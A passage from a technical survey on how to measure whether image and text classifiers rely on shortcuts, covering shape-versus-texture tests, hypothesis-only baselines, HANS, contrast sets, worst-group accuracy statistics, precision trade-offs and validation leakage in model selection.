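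The comparison between texture and shape is weaker than it appears from these numbers, because the edits differ in strength. The smoothing filter left 55% and 49% of the original texture on two measures, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 21% and 15% of the original shape on two measures of shape. A network could therefore lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle destroys more. Comparing networks with each other, or with people, on the same edit avoids this problem.

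Shuffling also adds sharp edges between pieces that don't belong together. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the networks, and that some modern training methods use alterations similar to their tests. Such training could explain part of the modern ResNet-50's advantage.

Still, the low score for local shape is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the texture hypothesis. The shuffled pieces keep their texture, so a network that needed only texture should have scored much higher. The two studies agree more on overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues argued that CNNs rely on local texture rather than an object's overall shape, and ResNet-50 with basic training kept 83% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues scrambled that shape. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether to call the small-scale patterns the network uses texture or local shape.

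The cue a network relies on most also varies with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several datasets from each of three fields. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance more than disrupting colour or texture. Networks for medical images relied more on colour, which matters in diagnosing skin and tissue samples, and networks for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A label such as "texture-biased" may therefore not apply to the same architecture trained on different data.

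### Why conflict and removal can give different answers

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each animal. A cat's shape counts 2 points towards "cat" and its fur counts 3, while an elephant's skin counts 3 towards "elephant". The network gives the answer with the most points, so it labels a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", by 3 points to 2. If all categories work this way, the network always picks the category that matches the texture in such images, and its shape bias is 0%.

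If an evaluator removes the texture instead, "cat" wins by 2 to 0, and accuracy doesn't fall. The network therefore looks entirely dependent on texture in the cue-conflict test but indifferent to it in the removal test. Both results are correct, because texture outweighs shape when they disagree, but either is enough when the other is missing.

Now suppose the network recognises an animal only when the animal scores at least 4 points. The network then needs both the shape and the fur, so it fails if either is removed. In the cue-conflict test, neither "cat" nor "elephant" reaches 4 points, so the formula for shape bias excludes the image. This network depends on texture more than the first one does, but the cue-conflict test can't detect the difference.

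The choice of test therefore depends on how the evaluator expects cues to change after deployment. A conflict test is better suited to cases where a cue may point to the wrong answer, as when a waterbird stands on land, while a removal test is better suited to cases where a cue may be missing, as when a camera records only in black and white.

Kim and colleagues propose a third design, REFINED-BIAS, which shows one cue at a time and measures how well a network recognises it. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten of the classes have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. For each image i, they rank all the network's possible answers and find the position r_i of the correct one. Sensitivity to shape is

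(1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

over the N shape images, and sensitivity to texture is the same average over the texture images. A correct answer in first place counts 1, one in second place counts 0.5 and one in hundredth place counts 0.01. Reporting the two sensitivities separately distinguishes a network that recognises both cues well from one that recognises neither, which the shape-bias formula can't do.

These images are clearer than the style-transfer ones. In a study with 88 people, agreement was 0.80 for the texture images and 0.29 for the cue-conflict textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. A baseline ResNet-50's sensitivity to texture, divided by the sum of its two sensitivities, was 0.49, or almost no preference. On the cue-conflict images, its preference for texture was 0.77.

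But the 0.49 figure doesn't settle the dispute. Kim and colleagues chose classes and images so that both kinds of cue would be easy to recognise, which makes a result near one half more likely. They also measured shape and texture on different objects. A network that recognises clocks by their shape and strawberries by their texture might still rely on texture when shown a clock with the texture of a strawberry.

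### Hiding one of two sentences

Text classifiers allow a simpler kind of removal, because many tasks combine two pieces of text and an evaluator can leave one out. The best-studied example is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another that is assumed to be true (the premise). The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) and neutral (it could be either).

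McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give two examples that are useful for comparing several tests.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of each example, here the hypothesis. Both rows have the same hypothesis, so the classifier must give the same answer for both. It will get one right and one wrong, which is no better than guessing.

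A classifier that sees only the hypotheses does much better on large datasets. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier this way. It was right on 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a dataset whose premises are photo captions. Always giving the most common label would have been right on 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which draws its premises from many kinds of text, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

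The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They had to write one sentence for each label from a given premise, so they developed routines. For a contradiction, they often added a negative word such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For an entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a reason. The instructions may have contributed, because their sample entailment replaced dogs in a field with animals outdoors.

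*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) tested the same idea on ten datasets. A hypothesis-only classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and 86.6% on SPR, where the best published result for a system that used both sentences was 80.6%. On DPR, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, it did no better than always guessing the most common label. DPR's hypotheses are copies of the premise with a pronoun replaced by the right or wrong noun, so nobody had to invent a sentence to fit a label.

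These results show that the datasets contain clues, but a classifier that receives both sentences may not rely on those clues. To test whether it does, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into Easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and Hard examples, which it got wrong. The best of three standard networks scored 93.4% on the Easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the Hard part.

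They conclude that such networks rely heavily on the clues. The gap of 21 points partly supports this, but a network that copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the Hard examples, so 72.7% is also evidence that the network made good use of the premise. The Hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons. For example, a hypothesis with no obvious clue may have a subtler relation to the premise.

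Editing the premise avoids this comparison between different examples. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input baseline classified correctly and rewrote the rest of the input so that the correct label changed but the clues in the unedited part still pointed to the old one. They found that models trained on the full input could use the new context to override even strong clues. A high partial-input score is therefore a reason to test whether a model relies on the clues, but is weak evidence by itself that it does.

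An evaluator also can't simply delete the Easy examples. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if contradictions containing "no" are removed from the training data, "no" will appear mostly in the remaining entailment and neutral examples and become a clue for those labels.

### A baseline at chance can miss a bias

A low partial-input score doesn't prove that a dataset is free of bias either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng et al., 2019) demonstrated this by planting a bias in a dataset. One code word was added to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the label depended on the combination.

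In a simpler version with two labels, each premise contains the code word A or B, and each hypothesis contains C or D. The pairs AC and BD mean that the hypothesis follows from the premise, while AD and BC mean that it doesn't. If the four pairs are equally common, every code word appears equally often with both labels. A classifier that receives only one sentence can then do no better than guess, but one that receives both can score 100% without understanding either. In an extreme version of their dataset, Feng and colleagues found that both partial-input baselines performed at chance, while the full-input model reached perfect accuracy.

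Real datasets also contain clues of this kind, though imperfect ones. One is the number of words the two sentences share, which a classifier can't determine from either sentence alone. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Crowd workers often wrote an entailment by deleting part of the premise. A classifier could use this overlap as a shortcut that no hypothesis-only baseline would detect.

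### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test for this shortcut. They first counted how often it worked in MultiNLI's training data. The premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 2,158 examples labeled entailment and only 261 labeled non-entailment. Answering "entailment" whenever the words overlap completely would therefore be right for 89% of these examples.

In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care". A network could handle these cases by learning to detect negations, and still apply the overlap rule everywhere else.

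HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from templates to test three related rules.

- The overlap rule says that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. It fails on "The actor was paid by the judge".
- The subsequence rule requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise. It wrongly concludes from "The doctor near the actor danced" that the actor danced.
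- The constituent rule requires that stretch to be a complete grammatical unit. It wrongly concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

Half the pairs for each rule are entailments. A network that follows the rules will therefore score 100% on that half and 0% on the other, or 50% overall. McCoy and colleagues report the halves separately, since a network that guessed at random would also score 50%.

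They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, a pretrained language model that was then among the best at this task. All four scored well on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but when it didn't, their accuracy was in most cases below 10%. BERT scored 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did better on some other constructions, scoring 39% on sentences about two people joined by "and".

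BERT could tell a subject from an object, since it did well on other tasks that require this. McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data, which contained too few examples where the overlap rule failed. All four networks did better when the researchers added HANS-like examples to the training data, though the networks may partly have learned the templates.

Sentences made from templates can be unnatural, such as the HANS premise "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". McCoy and colleagues reduced this problem by using only verbs that appeared in the relevant construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI. They also chose nouns that could plausibly be the subject or object of any of the verbs, so that a network couldn't find the answer from how likely each sentence sounded.

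### Contrast sets

HANS tests rules that the researchers suspected in advance. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends a method that doesn't require such suspicions. Experts make small changes to ordinary test examples that alter the correct label, without checking how any model responds. Any clues in the unedited words remain, even though the correct label has changed.

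The two sentences about payment form such a pair. Someone could start with "The judge was paid by the actor", swap the two nouns, and keep the hypothesis unchanged. This edit is almost the opposite of an adversarial example, because it changes the correct answer and isn't designed to fool a particular model.

Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every example in the set right. A hypothesis-only classifier and a classifier that follows the overlap rule each get one of the two payment examples right, so both have 50% accuracy and 0% consistency. For pairs in general, a model with 80% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 60% to 80%. It is 60% if the model never gets both examples of a pair wrong, and 80% if its errors always come in pairs.

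The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets, covering tasks such as reading comprehension, judging film reviews and checking statements about photographs. Producing around 1,000 examples typically took one person about a week. Models of the time did significantly worse on these than on the original test sets, by up to 25%, and consistency fell further.

Gardner and colleagues caution that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because they can expose a failure but can't confirm that a model has learned the task. A model that does well on them might still fail on other edits, since the experts make only a few of the many possible edits to each example.

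### Results for recent language models

The accuracies above for BERT and the other networks are historical, but BERT still has the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training scored 84.6% on MultiNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On the HANS pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow, it scored 9.5%. The paper's proposed method, which searches for shortcuts and then trains a model to discount them, raised this to 54.3%. The improvement is large, but the new accuracy is still close to chance, and it varied widely between three runs (standard deviation 18.9 points).

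BERT is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about today's large language models. Researchers still use HANS to look for shortcuts in larger models trained on MultiNLI. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does this with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained models from the LLaMA and Qwen families on a small part of MultiNLI. Its method improved their accuracy on HANS, mainly on the pairs where the overlap rule fails because the hypothesis doesn't follow. Ordinary training had therefore left avoidable errors on those pairs.

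A strong model given instructions instead of training examples can do much better on a contrast set. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) introduces a contrast set for misogyny detection with 416 items in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Small edits change whether a sentence uses a slur, mentions it or condemns it. Simple classifiers reached 68% to 93% accuracy and at most 82% consistency, while a frontier language model labeled all 416 items correctly.

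The result suggests that a current model can reliably apply such a distinction across minimal edits, at least when the prompt explains it, as it did here. It doesn't show how often the model would have overlooked the distinction in a general request to moderate comments. The comparison with BERT on HANS is also uneven, because BERT learned the task from thousands of examples in which word overlap usually gave the right answer, while the language model had no training examples for this task from which to learn a shortcut.

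Word overlap may still affect larger models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) examined how well they draw inferences from sentences with metaphors. Accuracy tended to be lower when the two sentences in a pair shared fewer words, and the paper suggests that overlap may explain some of the high scores. But accuracy was also lower for longer sentences, and pairs with little overlap may be harder for people too. Isolating the effect of overlap would require changing it while keeping the meaning and difficulty the same.

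*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies this kind of edit to a newer task, in which an automated judge reads the record of an AI agent's steps and identifies where the agent went wrong. The test moves one cue to another step and leaves the error in place. If the judge's answer moves with the cue, the judge is following the cue. The paper also measures accuracy, because a judge that depends on the cue may lose the right answer without choosing the step the cue moved to. The shape-bias formula misses this kind of dependence in images.

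## Choosing the score

Every benchmark described so far produces a long list of right and wrong answers, which an evaluator has to condense into a few numbers. Different summaries of the same answers can rank two methods in opposite orders.

### Weighting the groups

With K groups and accuracy a_g on group g, the two most common scores are

worst-group accuracy = min_g a_g

group-balanced accuracy = (1/K) · Σ a_g

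*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) defines both under these names, but other papers use different ones. Shrestha and colleagues call group-balanced accuracy "unbiased accuracy", while Yang and colleagues call it "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for an average over classes. On CelebA, their standard network has an adjusted accuracy of 86.9% and a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The balanced accuracy is higher because blond men are only a small part of the blond class.

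Shrestha and colleagues also define a family of scores that includes several of these as special cases:

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α · a_g / Σ p_g^α

Here p_g is the group's share of the training data. With α = 1, groups are weighted by their training proportions, and with α = 0 they count equally. Values above 1 exaggerate the training bias, and values below 0 give rarer groups more weight. The table shows an invented case, in which groups making up 95% and 5% of the training data have accuracies of 98% and 50%, alongside two CelebA networks from Shrestha and colleagues' comparison.

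| α | Invented case | CelebA, standard training | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.9% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| 0 | 74.0% | 80.3% | 88.5% |
| −1 | 52.4% | 47.0% | 81.1% |

Standard training scores four points higher at α = 1 and eight points lower at α = 0. The two networks score the same at an α of about 0.4. Someone who knows how common each group will be after deployment can use those proportions as weights and doesn't need α.

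As α decreases, the score approaches the accuracy on the rarest group, which isn't always the group with the lowest accuracy. When Shrestha and colleagues ran LfF on CelebA with LfF's default setting, the network classified 86% of blond men, the rarest group, correctly but had low accuracy on the other three groups. With a strongly negative α, this network would score well despite its low worst-group accuracy.

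Average accuracy should be reported with the group weights used to compute it. Kirichenko and colleagues weight the groups in Waterbirds by their training shares, which gives 98.1% for standard training and 94.2% for last-layer retraining (DFR). Yang and colleagues average over the test images without reweighting, where half of each kind of bird is on the wrong background, and get 84.1% and 92.3%. Their networks differ too, but the weights explain most of why DFR lowers average accuracy by four points in the first comparison and raises it by eight in the second.

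A fourth score, the majority/minority gap, is the accuracy on the majority groups minus the accuracy on the minority groups. Shrestha and colleagues compute it separately for each of the seven biases in Biased MNIST to see which ones a network relies on. But a small gap can mean the network does badly on all groups. With standard training, the network classified 74.6% of digits correctly when they had their usual colour and 38.7% when they didn't, a gap of 35.9 points. Reweighting by digit colour reduced the gap to 3.8 points but lowered the accuracies to 22.8% and 19.0%.

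### Small groups give noisy scores

The accuracy on a group is an estimate from a limited number of test images. If the true accuracy is a and the group has n images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(a · (1 − a) / n)

At an accuracy of 88%, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.6 points for the 9,767 non-blond women in CelebA's test set, ±2.5 points for the 642 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds' test set, and ±4.7 points for the 180 blond men in CelebA's. The worst-group score on CelebA is usually the accuracy on those 180 photographs.

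Training the network several times doesn't reduce this error. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.3% for DFR on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over five runs. That deviation measures only how much the result changes when the training is repeated. Every run used the same test photographs, so if the blond men in them happen to be unusually easy to classify, all five scores will be too high.

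The formula above is also unreliable for very small groups with accuracies near 0% or 100%. If a network gets 11 out of 11 waterbirds on land right, the formula gives a margin of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that this can make a chance difference look statistically significant. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 74% to 100% for the same 11 waterbirds. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, uses this interval for accuracy and lets the user exclude groups below a chosen size. Excluding small groups makes the results more stable, but Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, object that it can further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how well the model works for them.

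Taking the minimum over several noisy group accuracies adds a second problem, a downward bias. The lowest measured accuracy can't exceed the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, so its average over many possible test sets can't exceed the true worst-group accuracy and is usually lower. Suppose a network has a true accuracy of 88% on each of four groups with 180 test images each. The expected minimum is about 85.5%, because at least one group will usually score below 88% by chance. With 16 such groups, it is about 83.7%.

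This bias is negligible when accuracy is far lower on one group than on the others, as it is for blond men under standard training. It is largest when accuracy is about equal across all the groups, which is the goal of mitigation. The score therefore tends to slightly understate how much the most successful methods have helped.

Lum and colleagues show that scores for the differences between groups have the opposite bias and make the differences look too large. In the example with four equal groups, the expected gap between the best and worst measured accuracy is about five points, although the true gap is zero. For the variance of accuracy across groups, they derive the exact error:

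expected measured variance = true variance + average of σ_g²

where σ_g is the standard error of group g's accuracy. An evaluator can estimate the last term and subtract it.

Bootstrapping, a common way to get an interval, doesn't remove the bias. It repeatedly draws new test sets at random from the original and recalculates the score each time. Each draw adds sampling noise to accuracies that already contain some, so Lum and colleagues subtract the noise twice. In a real dataset about people's incomes, the usual measures had found statistically significant differences between groups, but the differences were no longer significant after this correction.

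*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that adding groups can only lower worst-group accuracy. If an evaluator splits a group in two, the accuracy on at least one half must be equal to or lower than the accuracy on the whole group. Worst-group scores are therefore not comparable between a dataset with four groups and one with hundreds.

NICO++ has 60 classes and six settings, which gives 360 groups. Yang and colleagues planned to test on 50 images from each group, so each group's accuracy should be a multiple of 2%. But two of their algorithms have a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% in every run, so that score must come from a group with fewer images, perhaps only a handful. *Stylized Meta-Album* suggests using the few worst groups instead of the single worst, so that the score depends less on one odd group.

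Group-balanced accuracy is steadier still. For the Group DRO network on CelebA, its margin of error is about ±1.5 points, compared with ±5.8 for accuracy on blond men alone. But it can hide an important difference in accuracy on one group. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output values, scored 88.6% to Group DRO's 88.5%, yet it classified only 73.3% of the blond men correctly, compared with 80.0% for Group DRO. That difference is also uncertain, because it amounts to 12 photographs.

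### When errors only move to another group

Shrestha and colleagues' results for each CelebA group suggest that a worst-group score can rise for a reason other than the network getting better at the task. The last column of the table gives the estimated number of errors that Group DRO added or removed, based on the number of test images in each group.

| Group | Test images | Standard training | Group DRO | Change in errors |
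|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 9,767 | 95.9% | 90.9% | +488 |
| Non-blond men | 7,535 | 99.3% | 91.2% | +610 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 83.3% | 92.1% | −218 |
| Blond men | 180 | 42.8% | 80.0% | −67 |

Group DRO corrected about 285 errors on blond people and made about 1,100 new ones on everyone else. Group-balanced accuracy still rose by eight points, because it gives one blond man as much weight as 42 non-blond men.

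Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods tilt predictions towards either the minority or the majority and fail to learn the intended feature. A simple model helps to check this. The network gives each photograph a score for "blond" and applies the label if the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more blond people but also mislabels more of the others. If the scores of blond and non-blond people follow bell curves with the same spread, the distance between the two curves is

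d = Φ⁻¹(share of blond people labelled blond) − Φ⁻¹(share of non-blond people labelled blond)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The AUC for ranking blond people above non-blond people is then Φ(d / √2), whatever the threshold.

For men, this gives an AUC of 0.946 with standard training, 0.940 with Group DRO and 0.957 with spectral decoupling. For women, the AUCs are 0.972, 0.974 and 0.983. By this estimate, Group DRO barely changed how well the network distinguishes blond from non-blond hair, while spectral decoupling slightly improved it, so the two methods may have reached almost the same group-balanced accuracy in different ways. These differences in AUC are small, and with 180 blond men and a single run, those among men could be due to chance.

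But Group DRO did more than lower one threshold for everybody. The standard network wrongly labelled 0.7% of non-blond men and 4.1% of non-blond women as blond, while the Group DRO network did so for 8.8% and 9.1%. Its error rates for the two groups were nearly equal, as one would expect if it relied less on gender. Using a lower threshold for men would probably give a similar result with the standard network, without training a new one. Whether this counts as robustness depends on whether the aim is to treat the groups alike or to recognise hair colour more accurately.

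### The cost in precision

Accuracy on blond men is the share of them that the network labels blond, also known as recall. A user of the network often needs to know the reverse, which is how many of the people it labels blond really are. This is precision:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Suppose a network recognises 88% of the 180 blond men and wrongly labels 5% of the 7,535 non-blond men as blond. It then labels 158 blond men and 377 non-blond men as blond, so its precision among men is only 30%, even though its accuracies on the two groups are high, at 88% and 95%. To reach a precision of 50%, it could mislabel only 2.1% of the non-blond men.

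The real networks show the same effect. In Shrestha and colleagues' results, the standard network's precision among men is about 59% and Group DRO's is about 18%, so about four in five of the men that the Group DRO network classifies as blond are not blond.

Yang and colleagues report worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. Across their models, it tended to fall as worst-group accuracy rose, which they call a fundamental trade-off. They found a similar pattern for calibration error, the gap between a network's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a network is 90% confident about a set of images but gets only 80% right, the error for that set is ten percentage points.

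The table shows some of their results for networks trained with group labels available. They chose each method's settings by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, to find the best that method could do.

| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, standard training | 62.6% | 76.4% | 3.3 |
| CelebA, Group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 8.0 |
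| CelebA, DFR | 90.4% | 63.2% | 8.9 |
| Waterbirds, standard training | 69.1% | 60.7% | 12.9 |
| Waterbirds, Group DRO | 78.6% | 70.9% | 9.1 |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 91.0% | 77.5% | 7.1 |

The trade-off is common but not inevitable. CelebA fits the claim, but on Waterbirds the methods with better worst-group accuracy also have better precision and calibration. The difference probably comes from the composition of the test sets. Half of the landbirds in the Waterbirds test set are on water, and a network that relies on the background mistakes many of them for waterbirds. Relying less on the background removes these false positives. In CelebA, few people are blond, so a network that finds more of them by applying the label more freely will also mislabel many others.

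Worst-case precision can also hide the group where the problem is most severe. By the same calculation as above, the precision of Shrestha and colleagues' Group DRO network is about 61% for all the people it labels blond, but only 18% for the men among them. The overall figure is much higher because most of the people it labels blond are women.

Unlike accuracy on a group, precision depends on how common each group is. If half of all men were blond, the same Group DRO network would have a precision of about 90% among men. Low precision on CelebA therefore isn't evidence that the network relies on gender. But it matters to anyone who has to act on the predictions, and Yang and colleagues rightly call high worst-group accuracy with low precision alarming in medical diagnosis, where each false positive is a patient diagnosed with a condition they don't have.

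### Features learned and features used

A low worst-group score may mean that a network never learned the intended feature, or only that it gives the feature too little weight. These problems need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to test the network on images with plain grey backgrounds, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, but removing a feature can leave a clue behind.

Blacking out a spurious feature may not remove its influence, as the Dominoes dataset illustrates. Each image in Dominoes has two halves. The top half is a handwritten 0 or 1, which serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half is the intended feature, such as a coat or a dress, and is harder to recognise. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network that relies on the top half may treat a blacked-out top half as a 1.

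Last-layer retraining avoids this problem because it leaves the images unchanged. It also leaves the rest of the network's features unchanged, so if worst-group accuracy rises sharply, those features must already have contained the necessary information. The table gives results for four datasets, with average accuracy weighted by the training proportions.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, last layer retrained | Average, standard training | Average, last layer retrained |
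|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In Dominoes, when the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and had 0% worst-group accuracy. Retraining the last layer still gave high accuracy when the bottom half was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or a truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1. In that case, the network had apparently not learned enough about the intended feature. When the halves matched in 99% or 95% of training images, retraining came close to the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of image.

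The same test can show what a mitigation method has changed. A follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022), used last-layer retraining to compare features across methods. Kirichenko and colleagues report that features from standard training were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as Group DRO. This fits the results of Yang and colleagues, who gained 8.1 points under spurious correlation by balancing the final layer and lost 0.3 points by balancing the rest of the network. Much of what a method like Group DRO achieves on these datasets may therefore come from how the final layer weighs features that standard training also learns.

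The large gain on CelebA is weaker evidence than the gain on Waterbirds that the network had learned features it wasn't using. On CelebA, DFR fits the new final layer to data in which half the people are blond, so the layer applies that label more readily, and that change alone may account for some of the extra blond men it finds. DFR's low precision on CelebA fits this explanation, whereas precision rose on Waterbirds. Even on Waterbirds, the network may have learned many of the unused features in pretraining, because DFR did little better than guessing when Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch.

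A high score after retraining also doesn't prove that the network now ignores the spurious feature. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Information about the spurious feature still reaches the final layer, and retraining on a small balanced set may not reduce its weight to zero.

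Retraining the last layer also can only partly change a strong preference. Kirichenko and colleagues tried it on ResNet-50 with the style-transfer version of ImageNet, in which texture doesn't predict the label. The network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a network trained entirely on those images. The original features contained some unused information about shape, but most of the difference between the original network and the fully trained one came from changes to the features.

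### Which scores to report

For a dataset with a few groups, the most useful result is a table of each group's accuracy and number of test images, for both the new method and standard training. Readers can use it to calculate worst-group accuracy, group-balanced accuracy, the majority/minority gap, Acc(α) and the margins of error. With two classes, they can also calculate precision, overall or within each group, as the CelebA figures above show. If a paper reports only worst-group accuracy, readers can't calculate the other measures.

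The table can't show whether a method has made the network better at separating the classes or has only moved a threshold. Reporting the AUC separately for each value of the spurious feature, such as men and women, would show this directly, without the assumption about bell curves. Calibration error belongs in the report too if people will use the network's confidence to make decisions.

With hundreds of groups, a full table is impractical and many of its entries would be mostly noise. Group-balanced accuracy is then a more reliable summary than the worst-group score. If the worst-group score is reported, it should come with the group's name, size and a Wilson interval. That interval is still too narrow, because it doesn't account for the evaluator having picked the group for its low accuracy.

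## Tuning without knowing the test distribution

Each score in the earlier sections comes from one trained network, but researchers usually train many and report the one that scores best on validation data. They vary hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters. They also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved after each epoch. These choices can matter as much as the training method. Sagawa and colleagues trained three Waterbirds networks with the standard method, differing only in settings like these, and their worst-group accuracies ranged from 6.7% to 60.0%.

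### How validation data leak the answer

Suppose a researcher has trained two networks on Waterbirds. One classifies images by the background alone, while the other uses the bird and is right 90% of the time on any background. On validation images drawn like the training set, the first network scores 95% and the second 90%, so the researcher keeps the first. If the validation images instead show each kind of bird equally often on each background, the first network's score drops to 50% while the second's stays at 90%, so the researcher keeps the second.

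Neither network used a group label in training. But the researcher learned from the balanced validation images that the background would stop predicting the label, and a researcher testing robustness to an unknown shift should not have that information.

The real Waterbirds validation set is balanced in this way, so it leaks even to someone who never looks at the group labels and selects by plain accuracy. Some of Yang and colleagues' results may reflect this. With group labels, last-layer retraining (DFR) had a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Without any, it still reached 89.0% on Waterbirds but only 73.7% on CelebA. If DFR refits the final layer on validation images, giving the two kinds of bird equal weight also balances the backgrounds, whereas giving blond and non-blond people equal weight in CelebA doesn't balance gender. (The figures with labels come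 from settings chosen on the test set, so both gaps are probably somewhat too large.)

Validation data drawn from the training distribution don't leak information about the test distribution, but they can favor models that rely on the shortcut. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high accuracy on such data often did poorly on the shifted test set, and attributes much of the problem to the spurious correlation in the validation data.

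### Three information settings

Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings by where group labels are available.

- In both the training and the validation data. Group DRO can then train on the groups, and the researcher can select by worst-group accuracy.
- In the validation data only. The researcher can still select by worst-group accuracy, but a method that needs groups in training has to use the classes instead.
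- In neither. Selecting by worst-group accuracy then becomes selecting by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the label where the network does worst.

Many methods that don't use group labels in training belong to the second setting. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes a line of methods that need no group labels "except for model selection". Using group labels there can make a large difference. When Yang and colleagues tested one of these methods, Just Train Twice (JTT), without group labels even for model selection, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 48.3%, below the 57.6% of standard training.

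*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection (selection using information about the test distribution), at least for methods presented as needing no group information. This seems right as a rule for comparing methods. But the second setting is also realistic for many users, because labelling a validation set takes much less work than labelling a training set. CelebA, for example, has 19,867 validation images and 162,770 training images. A comparison is unfair when only one of the methods was tuned with group labels, or when the paper doesn't disclose that they were used.

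Shrestha and colleagues' main comparison shows how easily the settings can be confused. They recommend that researchers focus on methods that need no bias labels, such as Learning from Failure (LfF), which did best on Biased MNIST. But they chose every method's hyperparameters by group-balanced accuracy on validation data, which requires those labels. Their evidence for LfF therefore applies to the second setting, and someone without group labels might have tuned LfF less well.

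Labels in the training data matter only for methods that use them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, these labels greatly improved Group DRO but didn't help standard training or JTT.

### DomainBed's selection policies

Much of the current practice comes from research on domain generalisation, where a network trains on data from several sources, called domains, and has to work on a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that researchers in this field often didn't explain how they had chosen their hyperparameters. The paper's benchmark, DomainBed, compares three policies for choosing them.

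- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the data from each training domain and selects by accuracy on all of it together. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a network without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each domain in turn. The researcher picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the domains. This assumes that the new domain will differ from the old ones in much the same way as they differ from each other.
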